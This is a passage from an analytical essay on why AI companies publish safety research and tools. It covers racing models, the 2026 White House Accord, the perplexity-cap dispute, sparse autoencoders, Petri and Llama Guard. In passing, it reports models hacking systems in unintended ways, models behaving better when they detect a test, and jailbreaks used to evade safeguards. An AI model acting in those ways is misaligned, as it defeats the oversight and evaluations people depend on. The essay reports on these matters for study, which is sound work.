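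*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to compare one company slowing down alone with all companies following a common rule. The model covers three companies during a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they devote half their computing power to making models more capable, and the period lasts 18 months. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one company slowed to the pace set by that rule, its rivals would reduce the share of computing power they devote to making models more capable from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%.

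The 75% starting risk is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%. These figures are not predictions, and the comparison between policies is more informative than the risk levels. One company's restraint achieves roughly a quarter of what the common rule does, so a company worried about the risk gains far more from a policy that rivals copy or a government enforces than from one it follows alone.

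Gan also finds that if every company instantly published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, so the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is a theoretical limit, since real companies publish late and withhold a lot, but it goes against the usual view that openness speeds up a race.

A company may support regulation to ease the race with its competitors or to gain an advantage over them, and the rules it backs can look the same in a press release. A company that wants to ease the race should support limits that would hold back its own best models, even when it is ahead, whereas one that wants an advantage should prefer rules it already meets. The big developers already meet most of SB 53's requirements, so their support for it is weak evidence of either motive.

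### The White House Accord

Companies can also shape standards without passing any law. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to put four layers of control in place, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

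- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Much of this was familiar, since the leading developers already tested for these dangers under their own frameworks and several used outside evaluators. The requirement that models must not hack into systems in unintended ways was more topical, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed such incidents.

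The accord also came from a company. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch at which the executives agreed to it, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Huang and officials reportedly also helped shape the text. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies didn't sign.

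Meta had refused to sign the EU Code a year earlier, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The accord is much easier for companies to accept because it sets no penalties or timetable and doesn't require them to publish their audit results. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation the official American response to a series of safety failures. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same words, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

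How Zuckerberg did this matters more for the economics of publishing than what the accord says. He influenced a national standard within about a week, using a short draft and his contacts, whereas Anthropic's policy took two years to reach Californian law. If access to a president works faster than published research, the influence a company gains from research is worth less, especially if the company already has that access. Publishing may matter more to smaller developers, and when regulators have to give reasons for their decisions.

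It is doubtful whether the accord will change anything. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a similar programme in the American chemical industry that then had no real penalties, improved their environmental performance more slowly than firms outside it. The accord does at least call for outside auditors.

Another weakness, according to Gan, is that the accord lets companies develop as fast as they like. In Gan's model, if every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. Part of the benefit is lost because companies race faster when the danger is lower. With the same share devoted to safety and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%. Gan does not model how well audits work, so they could be more or less useful than these results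 suggest. The regular meetings also carry a legal risk, because competition authorities may object when rivals meet to agree on how they will do business.

### The dispute over perplexity

A limit on the speed of AI development requires a way to measure how capable a model is, and OpenAI proposed one in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own figures to begin the comparison.

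Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of a huge body of text. In the second it learns, mostly by reinforcement, to follow instructions and solve problems. Perplexity measures the result of the first stage. The tester gives the model text it has never seen and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each piece that actually came next. For *N* pieces, the average loss is

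*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*,

and the perplexity is *e*^*L*. If the model always gives the right piece a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were guessing between two equally likely options. Lower is better.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's numbers as log-perplexity, which is the same as loss. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models have gone below 0.8, the level at which Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. That seems a small change for such a large difference in ability, so a limit set slightly too high could let through a much more capable model.

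Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross the next limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Brockman had asked other labs to agree on such limits.

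Pachocki admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In terms of the two-decision model, OpenAI gave up some of *E*, the value of exclusive knowledge, to gain influence over a possible standard. It probably lost little, because a rival that learns OpenAI's score doesn't learn how to match it.

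Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he had three objections to using it as a basis for limits.

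Loss misses much of what makes a current model capable because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ widely in what they can do. A company could also easily game the measure by training a model to look worse at predicting text while keeping its useful abilities. A limit on loss would also push companies to focus more on reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover.

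In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress could continue under a cap, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's perplexity and fitted an equation that predicted the finished model's score on a general ability index from that perplexity and the model's release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about 52% of the usual pace would remain under a cap, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

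By this estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. That supports Kaplan's objection but doesn't refute the proposal, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might welcome halving its speed. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. The historical trend also comes from a period with no cap, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would try harder to improve everything else.

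Ivanov's data did weaken another criticism, that OpenAI measured perplexity on computer code, which newer models are trained on more heavily. He got much the same result with code, web pages and other text. As an extreme example of gaming, he describes a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable.

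Each company has a commercial interest in which measure is adopted. A cap on loss would hurt a developer that is strong in pretraining more than one that is strong in reinforcement learning. The published curves don't show which of the two companies it would hurt more, because that depends on how much each could still achieve after reaching the cap. Kaplan's objections may therefore happen to suit Anthropic, but others can check them, and Ivanov's work had tested part of the argument before Kaplan published it.

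### How much of this is regulatory capture?

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. In AI, critics often accuse large companies of asking for safety rules that only they can afford. *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* (Harrison, 2025) makes this charge and cites US Vice President JD Vance, who said officials should ask whether such rules benefit the public or the incumbent requesting them. Kyle Harrison is a partner at a firm that invests in start-ups, so he has his own stake in lighter rules. He argues from incentives but doesn't show that a particular law kept a competitor out.

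The best systematic evidence on industry influence over US AI policy comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. They were less worried that companies would use strict rules against start-ups.

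| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Publishing safety research is most relevant to agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers pay attention to. A company can do this without misleading anyone. If it publishes good tests for biological weapons risk, that risk becomes easier to regulate than, say, the effect of chatbots on lonely teenagers, for which it may have published no test. The company can also gain status as officials come to see its researchers as the people who understand the problem.

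The study records what informed people believe about influence, but it can't show how much any channel changed the law. Seventeen interviews are also too few for a precise ranking, and they took place before SB 53, the EU Code and the accord. Later events fit the experts' concern fairly well. California moved from a bill that could have blocked a dangerous model to a law that mostly requires disclosure, and the federal government settled for a voluntary accord that a company had drafted.

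The EU Code is harder to explain in this way, because the companies evidently did not get everything they wanted. Campaigners complained in 2025 that the Commission had given model developers privileged access to the drafters. But the Code calls for outside testing and requires signatories to hold back a model if they judge its risks unacceptable, and Meta objected to it and refused to sign.

Defenders of company-made standards point out that outsiders can challenge a published method. Kaplan, for example, replied to Pachocki with data within 12 days. Outsiders could also see that Anthropic had loosened its security standard because both versions were public, whereas a private conversation with an official leaves them nothing to compare. This is a good argument for publishing rather than lobbying privately, but critics can most easily attack what a company includes in its document and may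 not notice what it left out. Starting from a company's draft also narrows the debate to the company's framing of the problem, and a regulator who only adjusts the thresholds may never ask whether companies should be setting them.

Officials often have little to start from besides what the companies publish. When Anthropic wrote its policy in 2023, few people outside the leading companies had tested frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the companies controlled access to the models. A government might have had to wait years for an independent method. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding research that does not depend on the industry.

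Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models, in May 2024. Anthropic later built Petri on top of Inspect, so a company's standard tool now depends on software that a government published.

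## Getting outsiders to continue the research

Just as Anthropic benefited from Inspect, a company that publishes its own work can benefit from what others add to it. Economists call this *follow-on research*, and academics, nonprofits and other companies do it at their own expense. The company can then use their findings, hire the researchers, and see which of its own projects look worth continuing.

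To benefit from outside research, a company needs people who can find it, judge it and apply it to the company's own systems. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named this ability *absorptive capacity* in 1990. Suppose outsiders spend $20 million on follow-on research, a tenth of it is useful to the company, and the company's staff can find and use half of that tenth. The company gets $1 million worth of research for free. If it had no researchers in the field, it would get nothing. But a rival with an equally good team would also get $1 million worth, because the outsiders publish their results.

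### When others build on a company's papers

*Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) measures what listed American companies gained when outsiders built on papers they published between 1990 and 2012. It gives the example of two IBM researchers who in 1986 discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. IBM cited their paper in 16 patents, worth an estimated $146 million. Outsiders cited it in 6,166 papers, and many others built on those. IBM cited this later work in another 563 patents, worth about $1.9 billion.

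Few corporate papers are that fruitful. Of the papers companies published from 1980 to 2000, which they have had the longest time to use, they cited only 7% in their own patents. For another 33%, their patents cited outside research that built on the paper. In the full sample, which runs to 2015, the shares are 5.7% and 22.4%.

The indirect links can be weak. Shvadron counts a paper as a descendant if it cites the original directly or through one or two other papers. The median paper in the main analysis had 2,081 descendants, so a company might cite one of them without having gained anything from publishing the original.

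A paper that attracts a lot of follow-on research may simply be better, and would then have led to more patents anyway. Shvadron therefore looked at whether a paper happened to share a journal issue with a famous author, which drew attention to it regardless of its quality. Publishers' staff usually grouped papers into issues in order of acceptance. Before researchers moved online in the early 2000s, they browsed whole issues in the library, so a famous author's paper brought readers to the others in its issue.

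Shvadron measured the fame of the two most prominent other authors in each issue by their h-index. An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Shvadron compared papers from the same journal and year, using about 156,000 papers from 1,522 companies. As a check, Shvadron repeated the analysis with famous authors from randomly chosen issues, who had no effect on follow-on research.

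The table shows what Shvadron's estimates imply for an average paper if its follow-on research doubles.

| Outcome | Average chance | Chance after doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The paper's company authors publish again | 51% | 59% |
| They file a patent for the company at least five years later | 30% | 37% |
| They are still publishing at the company at least ten years later | 25% | 33% |
| They write later papers with university researchers | 44% | 53% |
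| The company hires a prominent scientist who works on related topics | 8% | 12% |

These effects are probably too large to apply to every paper. An ordinary statistical comparison suggests that doubling follow-on research raises the chance of publishing again by about half a percentage point, compared with eight under the journal-issue method. Shvadron attributes the difference to readers who came across a paper by chance, because they were more likely to work in other fields and find unexpected uses for it. If so, the larger figures apply to an especially valuable kind of follow-on research.

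Shvadron's finding on staff seems to contradict Wu's finding that researchers with a new paper are more likely to change employers. But Wu compared researchers who had published with colleagues who had not, while Shvadron compared papers that attracted more follow-on research with papers that attracted less. Publishing may make researchers more likely to leave, and a strong response from outsiders may partly reverse this by showing the company whom to try to keep. Shvadron's measure also misses people who stayed at a company but stopped publishing.

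Companies seem to use outside interest to guide their own research. When a paper attracted more follow-on research, its authors later filed more patents, both those that cited this work and those that did not. Shvadron suggests that managers treat outside attention as a sign of quality and put more money into the work. Some evidence suggests this matters most for less prominent researchers, whose work managers probably find harder to judge.

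Companies gained most from follow-on research when they held a patent on a related invention, had done the original work without university partners, and worked in a field that few others had explored. There is weaker evidence that they also gained more where government funding was plentiful. Doing the work in-house probably helps because it builds the skills a company needs to use later research, which it may lack if it leaves the work to a university.

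A company also needs a business that can use the results. In 2004, researchers at Bell Labs, then part of the telecoms company Lucent, found a way to use electricity to control liquids on very finely textured surfaces. Lucent wanted it for batteries, but much of the follow-on research was about miniature laboratory devices. More than 2,400 patents cited that research, and none of them belonged to Bell Labs or Lucent.

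Shvadron doesn't show that publishing benefits companies more than secrecy, because the study has no unpublished research to compare with. It also doesn't measure whether the gains outweigh what rivals learn. Companies tended to patent less when outsiders' patents drew more heavily on the follow-on research. This correlation is consistent with rivals taking some of the value, but doesn't prove that they did.

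### How far this carries over to AI safety

AI safety has several of the features that helped companies in Shvadron's study. The field is fairly young, and governments pay for some of the outside research. The customers and computing power that protect the largest developers when they publish also help them profit from other people's findings, much as patents do in other industries.

One of Shvadron's case studies is close to AI. In 2008, Adobe published a paper on simpler video-editing tools, which needed software that could pick out the objects in a video. Researchers at Oregon State University cited the paper as a reason to develop better software for this, and other groups improved on their work. When Adobe applied for a related patent in 2013, it used outside methods as benchmarks for its own. Shvadron also cites a 2023 study by Jee and Sohn, who found a correlation between AI companies'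 publications, the outside knowledge that followed and the companies' later patents.

The timing is very different in AI safety, though. In Shvadron's data, a company took an average of 8.2 years to cite, in a patent, research that built directly on its paper, and 13.4 years for research three steps away. By then an AI developer will have replaced its models many times. But a developer can use a better safety test as soon as it reads about it. Patents are therefore a poor measure of the benefit in AI safety, and nobody seems to have a better one. Shvadron's main analysis also leaves out conference papers, where much AI research is published.

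Outsiders may also be unable to continue AI research that interests them. A chemist can often repeat an experiment from a good description, but someone who reads about the inner workings of a private model can't examine the model. Even with an open-weight model, the necessary tools may cost too much to build. A company that wants follow-on research may have to release the tools as well as the paper, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope.

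### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gemma Scope is a collection of *sparse autoencoders* that researchers use to study what Google's open-weight Gemma models represent as they process text.

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, and every layer of the model produces a new list. Researchers want to use these numbers to tell, for example, whether a sentence is about France or contains a lie. They can't do it one number at a time, because each number helps represent many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so each concept is a pattern across the whole list, and the patterns overlap.

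A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate neural network that splits an activation into a few patterns. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose the autoencoder has learned three patterns.

| Pattern | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storms | 1 | 0 |
| Pets | 0 | 1 |
| Idioms | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The model reads "it was raining cats and dogs" and produces the activation (3, 4). The autoencoder then takes three steps.

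1. It scores each pattern by multiplying the pattern's numbers by the activation's and adding up the results. Storms get 3, pets get 4, and idioms get 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.
2. It sets every score below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 4.5, only idioms remain.
3. It rebuilds the activation from the remaining scores. Here, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly right.

Storms and pets together would also give (3, 4), but they would use two patterns instead of one. Training pushes the autoencoder towards the simpler answer by minimizing

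‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of active patterns),

where *x* is the original activation, *x̂* is the rebuilt one, and *λ* sets the penalty for each active pattern. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few patterns.

The researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so they work out what a pattern means afterwards by looking at the text that activates it. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement, shows a pattern that responds to phrases such as "hit the nail on the head" and "knock their socks off", and apparently represents idioms.

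### What Google DeepMind gave away

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024 and a much larger successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of the 27B model | Every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the chat versions |
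| Sparse autoencoders | More than 400 in the main release, or more than 2,000 with variants | About 4,500 in the basic set, plus variants |
| Patterns in each | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Other tools | One set of transcoders | Transcoders for every layer, and tools that cover several layers at once |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | More than 1 trillion |
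| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |

The figure of 4,500 comes from multiplying a total of 188 layers across the five sizes by two versions of each model, three places in each layer and four autoencoders for each place. A *transcoder* is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a calculation inside the model. It uses a few active patterns to predict the numbers that come out of one part of the model from the numbers that go in.

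*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that training the first Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind put it at about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), describes the successor as the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab, but gives no comparable figure for computing power.

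A university group could train a few of these autoencoders, but hardly a full set. The training data for one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes, and the training software must read more than a gibibyte of it every second. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that most earlier work had therefore covered small models or one layer of a larger one. Some of the more ambitious projects had used private models, which outsiders could not study further.

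Google DeepMind also had more material than its own staff could examine. The first release contained more than 30 million patterns, although many overlap. One person spending a minute on each would need about 250 years of full-time work. AI models can draft labels for the patterns, but someone still has to work out which patterns matter.

Google DeepMind says researchers have used the first Gemma Scope to study why models hallucinate, how to uncover secret information stored in a model, and how to train safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) builds on Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model. ARENA, a course for people who want to work in AI safety, teaches with Gemma Scope, so some future job applicants will already know Google's tools.

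The release may also have made Gemma more attractive. Google DeepMind said it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best family of models for open research of this kind, and Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* presented Gemma Scope to developers as part of the Gemma range, alongside a new model and a set of safety filters. Researchers who choose Gemma for the tools will learn about Gemma rather than a competitor's model. Google can use their findings more easily than others can, especially if the findings also apply to its commercial Gemini models, which it develops with much of the same technology.

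### Learning that an idea is not working

In March 2025, eight months after the first release, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests from users. Some of these requests were disguised with a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards.

The simpler method was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the request is probably harmful. The probe learns its weights from examples that people have labelled. The team trained its detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks.

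The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single pattern from a sparse autoencoder could not fit its training examples. One that used about 20 patterns could, but it did clearly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice a flaw in its data. Harmful and harmless requests were formatted differently, for example in whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could exploit those differences.

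Smith and colleagues wrote that these results alone would not have made them change direction. But other researchers had been getting similar ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods did about as well at several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, including finding faults in datasets. Two of Google DeepMind's researchers co-wrote the paper. Other groups had been disappointed when they used autoencoders to make a model forget something or to steer its behaviour. Based on all these results, Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

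Shvadron describes this kind of guidance, except that here the outside results were discouraging. Such results can be worth more than a new discovery. If a research team costs $5 million a year and outside work persuades its managers to abandon a dead end one year sooner, the company saves $5 million. In the earlier example of the two-decision model, all the side benefits of publishing came to 4. Google DeepMind could act on the outside results partly because it had the absorptive capacity to judge them, having trained hundreds of autoencoders and run its own test.

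This may have been bad for outsiders. Smith and colleagues suspected that the whole field had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders, and Gemma Scope probably encouraged some of that effort by making such research easier. Shvadron found that papers citing a company's work were closer to it in content than the same authors' previous papers, which suggests that companies can pull academics towards their own interests. If a company points many researchers in the wrong direction, it learns something useful, but they could have spent the time on something better.

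The doubts have continued since Google DeepMind scaled back its own work. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose patterns were already known. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those patterns, even though they rebuilt the data fairly well. An autoencoder can therefore copy activations accurately without explaining them well.

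Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after it had lowered the priority of this research. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's post, acknowledges the change and says the team still hoped the tools would be useful to others. If the company no longer valued the tools, *E* (the extra profit from being the only one with a result) would be low, which is a good reason to publish in the two-decision model. That would explain why Google DeepMind shared the tools once it had them, but not why it paid to train more than a trillion parameters. Most of that expense probably came after the negative results, since Google released Gemma 3 in the same month as those results.

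Google DeepMind may have wanted to promote Gemma 3, or to have outsiders look for uses that its own team had missed, with little extra work for the company. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists many open problems for outsiders, such as how jailbreaks succeed and how a model does addition. The researchers say they are less excited about new designs for autoencoders. They also invite readers to compare autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, as the team itself had done. This would help check, with little work for Google DeepMind, whether it had been right to move on from autoencoders. The researchers may also have wanted to support a community they belong to, which would explain the release equally well.

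The report of negative results is harder to explain as a commercial move. It made a free Google product look less useful, and rivals could learn from it which research not to waste money on. A company that cared only about its advantage would probably not have published it, so the report suggests that the researchers were free to publish and wanted to help their field. But publishing did Google little harm, since the company doesn't sell sparse autoencoders, and it took little work because the team wrote up the results informally.

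### Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools

Some of the methods in Gemma Scope 2 came from Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic had developed *cross-layer transcoders*, which imitate calculations across several layers, and a way of using them to follow a model's reasoning. It released the software in May 2025, as its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes.

The software draws an *attribution graph*. Each point on the graph is an active pattern, and each line shows how much one pattern contributed to another. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show a pattern for Texas leading to one for Austin. This would suggest that the model worked out the answer in two steps instead of recalling it directly. Anthropic says the graphs show only part of what happens.

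Participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program led the project with Decode Research, an outside group. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of AI models, hosts the interactive version. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes this as Neuronpedia's first collaboration with Anthropic. The tools work on popular open-weight models, so outsiders can use them to study Gemma but not Claude. This let Anthropic share its method without revealing how Claude works.

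Others soon added to it. According to Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research, the start-up Goodfire and the nonprofit EleutherAI had written a joint account of the field by August 2025. By then, the code had a new version, and Neuronpedia had added a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and a way to change a pattern and see the effect.

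The most useful follow-on research for Anthropic may have come from Google DeepMind. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the two smallest Gemma 3 models and confirmed Anthropic's finding that these transcoders produce simpler graphs than single-layer ones. They also tested an extra connection that carries part of the input straight to the output, which made both kinds of transcoder more accurate. Google DeepMind paid for the experiment, and Anthropic can try the same change in its own research on Claude. Each company saved the other some work because Anthropic published its method.

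### Petri

Anthropic can use outside improvements to Petri more directly, and with much less absorptive capacity, because it runs the same software on its own models. A finding about Gemma's inner workings may not apply to Claude, but a good new test scenario in Petri will work on Claude straight away.

Petri's main weakness is that a model may realize it is in a test and behave better than usual. Dish, an add-on to the third version, makes the tests more realistic. Anthropic says it can run a test with the same standing instructions and surrounding software that a model has in normal use. Mitchell reports that the third version also separates the model that conducts the test from the model under test, so researchers can adjust each independently. Petri now works with Bloom, another free Anthropic tool, which tests one chosen behaviour in more depth.

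Britain's AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the public release, which gave Anthropic an outside trial of both the tool and the model. There is no public count of the scenarios or corrections outsiders have contributed since, or of the problems in Claude they have helped Anthropic find.

| | Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Circuit-tracing tools | Petri |
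| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released by | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What outsiders get | Trained autoencoders and transcoders | Code for drawing attribution graphs | Code and scenarios for testing behaviour |
| Models they can study | Gemma | Several open-weight models | Open-weight and private models |
| Users include | Academic researchers and the ARENA course | Google DeepMind and Neuronpedia | Anthropic and the AI Security Institute |
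| Who looks after it | Google DeepMind made both releases; Neuronpedia hosts the demo | Neuronpedia hosts the interactive version; responsibility for the code is less clear | Meridian Labs, since May 2026 |

Anthropic compared handing Petri to Meridian Labs with its earlier decision to give the Linux Foundation the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software. Meridian can now decide which improvements to accept, and may prefer tests that matter to other users over those Anthropic needs most. But a rival's engineers may be more willing to fix a tool owned by a nonprofit than one owned by Anthropic.

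## Giving away safety filters to support a model business

A free safety tool can benefit its maker, even if no outsider improves it, by leading people to use the company's other products. Economists call two products *complements* when each makes the other more valuable, like printers and ink. A safety filter, which checks the text going into and coming out of an AI model, is a complement to the model because many businesses won't put a chatbot in front of customers without a filter.

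Suppose every customer needs both a model and a filter, and the number of customers is 100 minus the combined yearly price in thousands of dollars. Suppose also that serving an extra customer costs the model's maker nothing.

| | Another firm sells the filter for $20,000 | The filter is free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most profitable price for the model | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Businesses that buy | 40 | 50 |
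| Model maker's revenue | $1.6 million | $2.5 million |

With a free filter, the model's maker can charge more and still attract more customers. If it kept its price at $40,000, it would have 60 customers and earn $2.4 million.

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) explain that companies pay for software anyone can copy because it helps them sell complementary products and services. Red Hat sold support for the free operating system Linux, so it earned more when more people used Linux. Hewlett-Packard released some of its code to help Linux run on its machines. Lerner and Tirole compare this to giving away razors to sell blades.

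They set two conditions for releasing software a company already owns. The company must expect to earn more from the complement, and the increase must exceed the profit it could have made from the software itself. In the example, revenue from the model rises by $0.9 million. If the model's maker had been selling the filter to those 40 customers, it would give up $0.8 million, and the remaining $0.1 million might not cover the filter's upkeep. AI companies have had less to give up, because OpenAI was offering its text moderation service for free by 2022.

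Free riding is a bigger problem, because a filter that works on text from any model also helps rivals sell their models. Lerner and Tirole expected companies to spend little on shared software for this reason, unless those who benefited formed a consortium.

### How Llama Guard works

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. It is a *safety classifier*, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe so that an application can block the unsafe text. It was part of Purple Llama, a set of free safety tools for people building on Meta's open-weight Llama models. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) said the project would help standardize such tools. A copy of Meta's launch text in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* mentions 100 million downloads of Llama models and says that collaborating on safety will build trust in the developers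 using open models. Meta's reasoning is close to the complements argument, though its language is more public-spirited.

Llama Guard is itself a small language model, and an application uses it in three steps.

1. The application sends it the conversation, a list of hazard categories with descriptions, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's answer.
2. Llama Guard replies "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, it adds the codes of the categories that apply.
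3. The application passes the text on or blocks it.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. Developers can use the probability that Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe" as a score and set the threshold at which their application blocks content.

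The categories are part of the input, so a developer can change them without retraining the model. The first version had six: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.

Llama Guard was cheap to make by the standards of AI research. Inan and colleagues started with the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. They saved some work by taking prompts from a dataset that Anthropic, a competitor, had published. They generated answers with another Llama model and had Meta's in-house experts label 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers. They then trained the model on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

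The results below use a score that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the filter flags) across all possible blocking thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Google's Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's own test, users' prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own test, chatbots' answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
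| OpenAI's moderation test | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, a public test | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's largest leads were on Meta's own test, which used definitions of harm that Llama Guard had been trained on and the other filters had not. On OpenAI's test, OpenAI's filter scored slightly higher until Inan and colleagues added two to four examples of each category to Llama Guard's instructions, which raised its score to 0.872. These figures are dated, but they show that a company could make a competitive filter from a small open-weight model and a modest amount of labelled data.

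### Later versions and LlamaFirewall

Llama Guard 3 came in several sizes and covered more languages. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists eight, including Hindi and Thai. In April 2025, Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* announced Llama Guard 4, which can check text and images together. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it has 12 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics processor and works with the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models. The default list of categories had grown to 14, including defamation, privacy and false information about elections.

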